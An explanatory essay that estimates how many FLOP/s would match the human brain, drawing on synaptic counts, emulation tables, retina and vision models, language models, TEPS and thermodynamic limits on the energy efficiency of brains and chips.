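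A more elaborate proposal by Benna and Fusi gives each synapse several interacting variables, some fast and some slow, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that this takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one number per synapse. When Kaplanis and colleagues added 30 such variables to each connection in an AI system, its running time rose by only a factor of 1.5 to 2. Some learning methods used in engineering need vastly more computation, because the amount grows much faster than the size of the network, but nobody Carlsmith spoke to thought the brain uses them.

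Lennie's energy budget for the cortex also suggests that learning would add only modestly to the estimate. After spikes and the upkeep of neurons' voltages, less than half of the energy is left for learning and everything else. If computation were proportional to energy, learning would therefore less than double the total. That assumption is doubtful, because a process that uses very little energy can take a great many FLOPs to simulate.

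Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event for learning, which again gives at most 10^17 FLOP/s. This is one of the least certain parts of his estimate. If a model must update each synapse's learning machinery every millisecond, rather than only when a spike arrives, even one FLOP per update would reach or exceed that maximum. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also tune its ion channels, which considerably outnumber its synapses.

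### Do slow processes add much?

Many of the brain's other processes are slow, so a program can update them less often. Growing new synapses is an extreme case. Zuo and colleagues found that adult mice gain and lose 3 to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps where most excitatory synapses form, over two weeks. If human synapses were replaced at that rate, a brain with 10^14 of them would form about 3 million a second. Even at a million FLOPs per new synapse, modelling this growth would add only 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

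Neuropeptides, a family of signalling molecules that neurons release, are also slow and imprecise. Leng and Ludwig estimated that it takes about 400 spikes to release a single packet of them at some nerve endings. The peptides then drift through the fluid between cells and affect whole groups of neurons, so one calculation can serve for many cells. Modelling these signals can therefore take little computation, even though they can drastically change how a circuit behaves.

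The argument is weaker for learning. Some lasting changes in a synapse depend on whether one neuron fired a few milliseconds before or after another, so a program may have to track fast events to model a slow change correctly. Marder also warned that slow and fast processes interact, and that researchers separate them partly because of the limits of experiments and simulations.

Glia are a harder case because some respond quickly and locally. Astrocytes, star-shaped glia that wrap around synapses, can react to nearby neurons in about 120 milliseconds and can detect single synaptic events. In zebrafish, they track how often the fish's efforts have failed and then make it change its behaviour. But glia are about as numerous as neurons, so if each took as much computation as a neuron, the total would roughly double. They probably take less, since Zhu and colleagues estimated that a non-neuronal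 cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

The argument about speed doesn't apply to electrical synapses, because current flows through them directly from one cell to another in a fraction of a millisecond. A model may have to update them at every step, which means 1,000 times a second if each step is one millisecond. If ordinary synapses are updated only when a spike arrives, about once a second, electrical synapses would have to be at least 1,000 times rarer to need fewer operations in total. They are rarer, but Carlsmith doesn't establish by how much. He leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as a minor part of the brain's information processing.

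### Emulating a brain

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into software in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take at different levels of detail by multiplying the number of things the program must track, the FLOPs per update and the updates per second.

| Level of detail | What the program tracks | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
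|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections between 10^8 groups | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| Spiking neural network | 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments of neurons | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Metabolites | 10^18 concentrations | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| Proteins | 10^19 concentrations | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10^4 | 10^27 |
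| Locations of protein complexes | 10^21 states | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 |

The entries are rough. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10 FLOPs per update for the spiking network, which with 10^15 connections gives 10^19, not the 10^18 they list. Their electrophysiology figure looks ten times too high, because it counts a full millisecond's computation for every tenth of a millisecond. The table spans 28 orders of magnitude, so errors of this size hardly matter.

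According to AI Impacts, participants in a 2007 workshop on emulation thought the most plausible levels of detail were the spiking network, electrophysiology and metabolites. They had an interest in emulation, so their opinion may not be typical. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs.

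An emulation has to preserve one person's memories and habits, wherever the brain stores them, while a machine that only has to match human abilities can store its knowledge in any form and ignore whatever doesn't affect the tasks. An emulation can also succeed without anyone understanding how the brain works, but it then needs more computation. When programmers simulated the MOS 6502 chip transistor by transistor, the simulation ran at a thousandth of the original's speed on a computer whose clock was a thousand times faster. It therefore needed a million times as many clock cycles as the original, because it copied the chip's transistors instead of only reproducing what the chip does. The ratio for the brain could be larger or smaller, but an estimate of 10^22 FLOP/s for emulating a brain is compatible with one of 10^15 FLOP/s for matching its abilities.

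### What large simulations have used

In the largest simulation that Sandberg and Bostrom describe, Izhikevich modelled 10^11 neurons, as many as in a human brain, and 10^15 synapses. He ran it in 2005 on 27 processors at 3 gigahertz. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days, or about 3.5 × 10^17 clock cycles in total. He didn't have enough memory to store the connections, so the program regenerated them at every step, and they were not copied from a real brain.

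A 2025 simulation of the whole mouse cortex had far fewer neurons but much more detail. It had almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 brain regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). It ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, and its neurons were based on the Allen Institute's data on real cells and their connections. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* reports that each neuron consisted of hundreds of compartments and that the program tracked the voltage and ion flow in each.

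GeekWire reported that the team needed up to 32 seconds on the whole of Fugaku to simulate one second. Fugaku can perform 4.42 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so a simulated second took as much as 1.4 × 10^19 FLOPs, or about 1.5 × 10^12 per neuron. At the same rate per neuron, simulating the 21 billion neurons of the human cortex in real time would require 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

That is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^22 for electrophysiology, but the agreement is mostly luck. They assumed 10,000 compartments per neuron rather than hundreds. The Fugaku figure is also calculated as if the machine ran at full speed throughout, which is unlikely for a program that has to pass spikes among 158,976 nodes. If each compartment needed as much computation as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, a few hundred of them would need only a few times 10^8 FLOP/s, thousands of times less than 1.5 × 10^12.

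Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side of the work, told GeekWire that a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of neurons, each simulated second would take more than five hours.

The mouse model can't learn, because its synapses don't change. It also lacks neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons, and detailed input from the senses. Arkhipov said that adding these properly would require much more experimental data than anyone has. It would also require more computation, both to run the model and to fit it to recordings. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* treats fitting as a separate and potentially large requirement, and leaves it out of its hardware estimates.

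## What do estimates based on machine vision and on communication give?

Functional estimates start from a machine that does the job of one part of the brain and scale up, so they avoid the question of how much biological detail a model needs. Most results fall between 10^12 and 10^17 FLOP/s, not far from the range given by counting synaptic events. Estimates based on the brain's communication can give 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but they use a ratio taken from computers that varies too much to be reliable.

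### Moravec's retina calculation

The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, suits this method because neuroscientists understand its job fairly well. It has about 100 million neurons and reports to the rest of the brain through the million fibres of the optic nerve. Each fibre carries signals about one small patch of the image, mainly differences in brightness across space or over time. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, therefore treated the retina as a device that makes a million edge or motion detections per image and handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection:

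10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, and so estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second. That is 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate assumed efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

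The result depends heavily on the scaling factor. In the 1980s, Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13, according to his *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Sandberg preferred the neuron count, arguing that the retina and brain differ too much in structure for volume to be a meaningful basis for scaling. The retina's weight is also uncertain. Moravec put it at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar at 0.4, which changes the result by a factor of 20.

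Moravec's 10^9 is probably too low for the retina itself. Carlsmith notes that besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to different light levels and suppresses vision while the eyes jump between points. People can also detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second, although they can't tell images apart at more than ten a second.

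### Predicting the retina's spikes

More recent models are built to predict exactly when ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve, will fire. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on recordings from salamander retinas as they responded to natural images. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, close to the 0.8 correlation between the retina's own responses to repeated showings of the same images. Batty and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next, and accounted for about 80% of the explainable variation in the responses of primate cells.

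Both networks need far more computation than Moravec's programs. The convolutional network takes 2 × 10^10 FLOPs to predict one cell's output for one second. Most of this processes the image, so the same network can predict other cells' output with little extra computation. Carlsmith assumed that 2,500 cells could share it, which gives 10^7 FLOP/s per cell and 10^13 for a million cells. If only 5 to 15 cells shared it, as in a typical experiment, the total would be about 200 times higher. For the recurrent network, he assumed no sharing and got a total of 10^14 FLOP/s.

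The table applies Carlsmith's scaling factors to all three estimates for the retina.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Moravec (10^9 for the retina) | Convolutional network (10^13) | Recurrent network (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
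| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

The energy row is the best one to compare with chips, because it is equivalent to measuring the retina's own operations per joule. A factor of 4,000 implies that the retina uses about 5 milliwatts, so Moravec's 10^9 instructions per second become 2 × 10^11 per joule, slightly below the figure for a V100. The convolutional network's figure becomes 2 × 10^15 per joule. One reason for caution is that the retina's light-sensing rods alone use about 2 milliwatts in the dark, and the rest of the brain has nothing like them.

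The high figures are weak evidence of how much computation the retina's job requires. As with Beniaguev and colleagues' model of a single neuron, a much smaller network might be enough, and predicting each spike may take much more computation than doing the retina's job. An ordinary image classifier uses about 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten colour images a second, each 224 by 224 pixels, finding edges in its early layers and then naming the object. The convolutional retina model uses twice as much on a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. The retina probably needs more than Moravec's 10^9, but 10^13 looks excessive.

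Scaling from the retina to the whole brain could give an estimate that is too low, because the retina changes less with experience than the rest of the brain and its signals flow mostly one way, while the cortex has many loops. The estimate could also be too high. Moravec argued that vision matters so much to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Several retina specialists told Carlsmith that they found the scaling fairly reasonable.

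### How much of the visual cortex does a classifier replace?

The visual cortex processes signals from the retina. Its neurons resemble the units of an image classifier in some ways, although nobody designed classifiers to copy them. Units in the early layers respond to edges at particular angles, as do many neurons in V1, the first area of the visual cortex. Researchers have also used such networks to generate images that make neurons in a later visual area fire faster than natural images do.

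Carlsmith's estimate starts from EfficientNet-B2, a classifier that uses 10^9 FLOPs per image. Given five guesses, it includes the right label 95% of the time, about as often as a person does. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the machine needs 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up. The whole-brain estimate is then

C = 10^10 × (extra computation needed to match human vision) ÷ (share of the brain replaced)

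| Estimate | Extra computation | Share of visual cortex replaced | Share of the brain's neurons | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 times | 10% | 0.1 to 1% | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 100 times | 1% | 0.01 to 0.1% | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1,000 times | 1% of V1 only | 0.003 to 0.03% | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up". The extra computation allows for several ways classifiers fall short of people. EfficientNet-B2 chooses among 1,000 categories, while people may know 30,000. It takes in about 150,000 numbers per image, while the optic nerve has a million fibres. Classifiers of its time also did much worse on ObjectNet, a set of photographs meant to be less predictable than usual, and a model that did better used about 100 times as much computation. The factor of 1,000 is that 100 multiplied by a further 10, which is a guess.

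The share of the brain that a classifier replaces is even harder to estimate, because the visual cortex does much more than classify. In mice, V1 activity also reflects how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze. One way to estimate the overlap is to measure how much of V1's activity a classifier can predict. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in monkeys. In about half of them, the image explained an appreciable part of the variation in firing, 28% on average, and a model based on a classifier captured about half of that. Multiplying these three fractions gives about 7%. If the classifier replaces 7% of V1 and needs 100 times as much computation to match people, the estimate for the whole brain is between 5 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

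But a model can predict neurons' activity without doing the same work as the neurons. Kording pointed out that a trivial fact about a computer could account for half of the variation in its transistors' activity. There may not even be an answer to the question of what fraction of the brain's visual work a model does. Carlsmith compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Even saying "at least a millionth" assumes that there is a true fraction.

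The estimate is still somewhat useful as a check on the synaptic count. It comes out well above 10^17 FLOP/s only if the classifier does less than a thousandth of the computation in 1% of V1. That fraction seems low for a program whose features resemble V1's so closely, which is some evidence that 10^17 FLOP/s is high enough.

### Drexler's and Kurzweil's comparisons

Eric Drexler used the same reasoning in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He compared three AI systems with the parts of the brain that do similar work and concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw computing capacity. He used 10^15 FLOP/s as a convenient reference point, roughly what a laboratory could buy for $150,000 in 2017. His inputs imply a much lower figure for the brain, as the table shows.

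Kurzweil had made similar comparisons in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). One used a model of the auditory system by Lloyd Watts and colleagues. The model covered about 15 brain regions, and Watts's team tested it against human hearing, according to Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*. Another comparison used a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum.

| Task | Machine's operations per second | Assumed share of the brain | Implied figure for the brain |
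|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ten images a second (Drexler) | 10^10 | 10^-3 | 10^13 |
| Transcribing speech (Drexler) | 10^9 | 10^-3 | 10^12 |
| Translating a sentence a second (Drexler) | 10^11 | 10^-2 | 10^13 |
| Locating sounds (Kurzweil) | 10^11 | 10^-3 | 10^14 |
| Simulating part of the cerebellum (Kurzweil) | 10^8 | 10^-7 | 10^15 |

The cerebellar figure is the least informative for the whole brain. Using it means assuming that every neuron needs the same 10,000 calculations a second, but most cerebellar neurons have few synapses. Kurzweil allowed for such errors by using 10^16 calculations a second for the whole brain.

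Drexler's argument is more robust than his individual guesses. The brain would need more than 10^15 FLOP/s only if translation took up less than a ten-thousandth of its activity, image classification less than a hundred-thousandth and speech transcription less than a millionth. He found it implausible that these tasks use such small fractions of the brain's activity.

These estimates are weak because they use only tasks that machines could already do, and machines are likely to master tasks that take few operations before those that take many. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great deal of brain activity, but a computer does it in one operation, so the same method would give the brain an absurdly low rating. Vision and speech are fairer tests because evolution shaped the brain for them. Even so, the brain may do much else while it listens to a sentence, and the method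 treats a program that only transcribes the words as equivalent to all of that activity.

### What language models add

Language models do a far wider range of work than Drexler's three systems, so there is less room to pick an easy task. For each token, a model multiplies and adds once for every active parameter, meaning each weight it uses for that token. That is two FLOPs per parameter. Suppose a model has 10^12 active parameters and writes ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk:

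2 × 10^12 FLOPs per token × 10 tokens per second = 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s

This leaves out the work of looking back over earlier text, which grows with the length of the text. Leading AI companies rarely publish the size of their models, so 10^12 is only an illustration, and the result is proportional to model size.

If such a model does a piece of written work as well and as quickly as a person, then 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s is enough for that work. That doesn't mean the brain performs 2 × 10^13 operations per second, because the work may occupy only part of it. If it occupies a tenth of the brain, scaling up gives 2 × 10^14, and if it occupies a hundredth, 2 × 10^15. Nobody knows the share. A model also stores far more facts than any one person, so some of its parameters do work that no brain does. But it doesn't have to control a body, and its weights normally stay fixed while it works, whereas a brain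 keeps learning.

Many models also write long passages of reasoning before they answer. If a model writes 1,000 tokens to solve a problem that takes a person ten seconds, it has to run at 100 tokens a second to finish in the same time, which raises the figure to 2 × 10^14 FLOPs per second. A fair comparison therefore has to use the FLOPs for a finished task rather than for a token.

Sources also disagree about how the computation needed to run an AI relates to the brain's. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the brain's computation is a good upper bound on what a human-level AI would need. It also cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks such an AI could need extremely little, and a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that it would need orders of magnitude more. If the brain is an upper bound, a language model that used 10^17 FLOP/s to do a person's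 job would only show that the model was inefficient.

### Traversed edges per second

A computer also has to move information between its parts, and this limits many programs more than arithmetic does. Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures how well a computer moves information. In the test, the computer searches a huge random network of points joined by links, called edges. It starts at one point and works outwards until it has reached all the others it can. The score is the number of edges it follows each second.

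AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats neurons as the points, synapses as the edges and each spike arriving at a synapse as one edge followed:

(1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

To convert this into arithmetic operations, AI Impacts found that eight supercomputers each performed roughly 500 to 600 FLOPs for every edge they could follow. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

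The brain's TEPS figure is its number of synaptic events per second, so this estimate is not independent of those that count synaptic events. Converting TEPS to FLOPS amounts to assuming that a synaptic event is worth 500 to 600 FLOPs, whereas Carlsmith allows 1 to 100. The higher result comes entirely from the supercomputers' ratio of FLOPS to TEPS.

Their ratio has not held. Graph500, which ranks computers on this test, lists Fugaku at 2.04 × 10^14 edges per second, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists it at 4.42 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which gives about 2,200 FLOPs per edge. Nvidia reports 4.1 × 10^14 edges per second for a cluster of 8,192 H100s, which is within the range estimated for the brain. At 10^15 FP16 FLOP/s per chip, the cluster can perform 20,000 FLOPs per edge. Counting only 32-bit operations on the ordinary cores cuts this to 1,300.

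With a ratio of 20,000 FLOPs per edge, the brain's estimate would rise to between 4 × 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP/s, although the brain itself is unchanged. The ratio reflects what engineers want from a machine, and AI companies want a lot of low-precision arithmetic. There is no reason to expect evolution to have produced the same balance between arithmetic and communication. Levy and Calvert calculate that the cortex spends far more energy on long-distance communication than on computation, so even 500 FLOPs per edge may be too many.

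AI Impacts says it did not investigate how similar the ratio is likely to be in brains. Each point in the test's network has 32 links on average, while a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 by AI Impacts' count. The brain's links are probably more local, which would make them easier for a computer to follow.

### Bandwidth and memory

Measuring communication in bytes gives a much lower estimate. Christiano assumed that a spike carries about 10 bits and estimated that the brain sends 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. A V100 moves 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. If the V100 is better than the brain at communication, one might guess that it is at least as good at arithmetic, which would put the brain at 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith has not checked these numbers and gives them little weight.

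Moravec supported his retina estimate with an argument from memory. Computers in 1998 typically had one byte for each instruction per second, so 10^14 bytes in the brain matched his estimate of 10^14 instructions per second. That match depended on the computers of the time, because a V100 performs about 3,000 FLOP/s per byte. At one byte per synapse, the brain stores 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, as much as 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, so the same argument would now give a higher estimate of 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the combined speed of those chips.

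Computers and the brain can be compared by the number of edges they follow per joule, without converting to FLOPs. In Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, the best machine on large networks followed 6.3 × 10^9 edges per joule. AI Impacts' figures imply that the brain, running on 20 watts, follows 9 × 10^11 to 3.2 × 10^13 edges per joule, which is 140 to 5,000 times as many. Much of this gap arises because the test makes a general-purpose machine look up edges scattered across its memory. IBM's TrueNorth, whose circuits are built to deliver spikes, would trail the brain by a factor of only 2 to 80.

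## How close are chips and the brain to the physical limits on energy use?

The physical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. An H100 uses 240 million times as much for each FP16 operation. If the brain has 10^14 synaptic events per second, it uses about 70 million times the minimum for each one. The practical limit for chips is much closer, since those built from today's kind of transistor can probably become at most about 200 times as efficient as the H100. Researchers disagree about whether the brain is already near the limit for a machine of its kind, and the answer depends mostly on what a synapse has to compute.

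### Landauer's principle

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. A memory cell that stores one bit has two possible states. Erasing the bit means putting the cell into a fixed state, whichever state it was in before, so two possibilities become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible microscopic states to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as many as the cell loses. They gain them by absorbing heat, and the minimum amount is

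E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this gives

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per bit

This minimum is called the Landauer limit. On 20 watts, the brain could erase at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Sandberg's figure in *Energetics of the brain and AI* is higher, at 1.6 × 10^22, because he put the Landauer limit at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. He apparently used the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693). Correcting this lowers his figure by a factor of 2.3.

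The limit applies only to erasing bits, so a computer that kept enough information to run every step backwards would have no such minimum. These reversible computers are so hard to build that nearly all chips erase bits constantly.

### From erased bits to FLOP/s

If we also assume that a computer could match the brain using no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, the limit on erasures implies that matching the brain would take at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

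The assumption that each operation erases only one bit looks generous, because a FLOP does far more than that. Hänninen and colleagues calculate that an efficient digital circuit erases 512 bits when it multiplies two 8-bit numbers. If each of the brain's operations erased that many, the ceiling would be only 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second. But that figure of 512 applies to a certain kind of circuit. DaemonicSigil (2023), a pseudonymous physics writer, points out in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that the two numbers contain only 16 bits between them. An ideal multiplier would therefore need to erase no more than 16 bits, which puts the ceiling at 4 × 10^20 operations per second.

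The assumption could still fail if some of the brain's useful processes erase very little information but take many FLOPs to imitate. For example, a pendulum swinging in a vacuum loses almost no energy, yet a program that predicts its position has to keep calculating. The known parts of the nervous system don't seem to work this way. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel gives the example of the signal to kick a leg. The nerves that carry it work irreversibly and use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires for so few bits.

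A more common objection is that the ceiling is much too high to show how much computation the brain really does. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expects the method to overestimate the brain's computation substantially, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon. He adds that some biological processes, such as building proteins, are very efficient. Jared Kaplan, another expert Open Philanthropy consulted, compared the method to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election.

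Kaplan still found the ceiling useful for answering people who think the brain's computation could be almost any amount. If one FLOP per erased bit is enough, matching the brain can't require 10^26 FLOP/s to track its proteins or 10^43 to track its molecules. The ceiling also fits Carlsmith's view that a requirement above 10^21 FLOP/s is unlikely.

Sandberg used the limit to ask how detailed a model of each synapse could be. If each of 100 billion neurons has 8,000 synapses, the corrected ceiling allows about 8 million erasures per synapse per second. A Hodgkin-Huxley model takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, so a computer running one for every synapse on 20 watts could erase only seven bits per FLOP. Sandberg concluded that synapses are fairly efficient computers. That follows only if reproducing what a synapse does requires a Hodgkin-Huxley model, and he notes that Izhikevich's simpler model needs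 about a hundredth of the computation.

### How far is the brain from the Landauer limit?

Published estimates of the gap between the brain's energy use and the physical minimum range from almost nothing to a factor of 10^11, because they rest on different assumptions about how many bits the brain has to erase.

The lowest estimate of the brain's power use relative to the physical limit comes from *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025). It assumes that the brain performs up to 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second and that each one erases 128 bits, the size of two double-precision numbers. Erasing that many bits takes at least 2.37 watts. The paper attributes about 3 watts of the brain's power to computing and communication, which is 1.26 times that minimum.

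Both inputs are very high. The rate is 62 times the top of Carlsmith's range, and nothing known about synapses suggests that they work to 64 bits of precision.

Sandberg's alternative estimate is at the other extreme. The activity of a network of neurons can be chaotic, meaning that small uncertainties about its state keep growing. Monteforte and Wolf calculated that in one simple model, this uncertainty grows by about one bit per neuron for each spike. Sandberg treated this as the information the brain discards, so each spike counts as roughly one irreversible operation on a single bit.

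The table compares these assumptions with two intermediate ones, using 20 watts for the brain throughout.

| Assumption | Bits erased per second | Minimum power (watts) | Brain's power relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11 spikes per second, 1 bit each | 10^11 | 3 × 10^-10 | 7 × 10^10 |
| 10^15 8-bit operations per second, 16 bits each | 1.6 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^-5 | 4 × 10^5 |
| 10^15 8-bit operations per second, 512 bits each | 5 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^-3 | 1.3 × 10^4 |
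| 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second, 128 bits each | 8 × 10^20 | 2.4 | 8 |

The middle rows are the most plausible, since they use a central estimate of the brain's computation and roughly the precision that synapses seem to have. In these rows, the brain uses at least 10,000 times as much energy as the physical limit requires. *Information thermodynamics* (2024), a review of the physics of neural computation, also finds that the brain uses much more energy than the Landauer minimum.

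### Where the brain's energy goes

Much of the gap exists because cells are built from large numbers of molecules and have to keep themselves running. Sandberg puts the energy a cell gets from one molecule of ATP at about 10^-19 joules, enough to erase 34 bits at the physical limit. Karbowski's *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) estimates that an average synapse in the primate cortex consumes 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per second, enough to erase 5 to 9 million bits each second.

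A spike takes much more. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* puts it at 23 picojoules, or 7.8 billion erasures.

Sandberg reports a rough budget by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that divides the brain's energy evenly between spikes and synapses. It assumes 10^-10 joules for a spike and 10^-14 joules for a synaptic event. With 10^11 neurons firing once a second and 10^15 synapses each receiving one spike a second, each half comes to 10 watts. Together they account for the brain's entire 20 watts and leave nothing for upkeep, so at least one of the inputs must be too high.

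In Lennie's more careful budget for the cortex, spikes take only 13% of the energy, and much of the rest goes to upkeep. Maintaining resting voltage takes 28% in neurons and 10% in glia. Releasing and recycling neurotransmitters and moving calcium together take about 1%. The remaining half or so goes to processes that don't directly involve signalling.

Other researchers attribute a much larger share of the brain's energy use to signalling. Karbowski found that as mammals' brains develop, energy use rises and falls with the density of synapses, and concluded that synapses use most of the cortex's energy, often close to 90%. The imaging study *Energetic cost of brain functional connectivity* attributed 70% of the brain's glucose use to spontaneous activity and 30% to basal metabolism. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*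 cites an energy budget in which synaptic transmission uses the most, mainly to pump back out the ions that flow into the receiving neuron.

These shares measure different things. Energy that rises with the number of synapses includes the energy used to maintain them, which Lennie would not count as spiking. The shares differ by at most a factor of seven, which is too little to account for the gap of 10,000 times or more between the brain and the Landauer limit.

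Levy and Calvert's estimate that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication is sensitive to method. Their first version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put computation twice as high and communication at just over 20 times computation, instead of 35 times.

*Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* assigns only a small part of the cortex's energy use to computation, and even that part is far from the Landauer limit. The paper puts the gap between a neuron's computation and the ideal number of bits per joule at a factor of 10^8. A rough check gives a similar answer. The paper's first version estimates that each neuron handles at least 7 bits per second, so Lennie's 19 billion cortical neurons would handle 1.3 × 10^11 bits per second on 0.2 watts. That is 7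 × 10^11 bits per joule, while the Landauer limit allows 3.4 × 10^20.

### The limit for CMOS chips

For chips, too, the Landauer limit is of little practical use. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls such limits "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". A more useful limit is the one for CMOS, the transistor technology on which nearly all present processors are built. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated it by adding up the energy that a 4-bit operation would need for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them:

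energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The range for each quantity runs from the best value that seems physically possible to one close to today's value or to industry forecasts.

| Quantity | Most efficient | Least efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 joules | 10^-18 joules |
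| Switches per 4-bit FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 farads | 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

The energy per switch starts at about ten times the Landauer limit because a transistor has to hold its state reliably against thermal noise. To estimate the number of switches, Ho and colleagues started from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier with 368 transistors. They rounded this down to 300 to allow for a tighter layout, and assumed that only a tenth of the transistors switch in any one operation. For the upper figure of 3,000, they assumed instead that all the transistors switch, and multiplied the number of transistors by ten to allow for control circuits. The H100 seems to have about that much overhead.

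Wires are harder to improve. Their capacitance per metre has stayed at about 2 × 10^-10 farads for more than a decade, and the 2022 industry roadmap projects no reduction over the following 15 years. The most efficient figure therefore assumes a tenfold improvement that is not in the roadmap. Shorter wires would help, and Ho and colleagues assume that wires will shrink in proportion to transistors.

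Lowering the voltage would help even more, because the energy depends on its square. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. The theoretical minimum for switching a transistor is 0.036 volts, but at that voltage a transistor that is off still passes about a quarter as much current as one that is on. Ho and colleagues thought that correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the gain, so they stopped at 0.1 volts.

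At the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, switching and the wires use about the same energy. Switching uses 1.7 × 10^-19 joules × 300, or 5.2 × 10^-17 joules, and the wires use 5.5 × 10^-17 joules. Together they use 1.1 × 10^-16 joules per operation, or 9 × 10^15 operations per joule.

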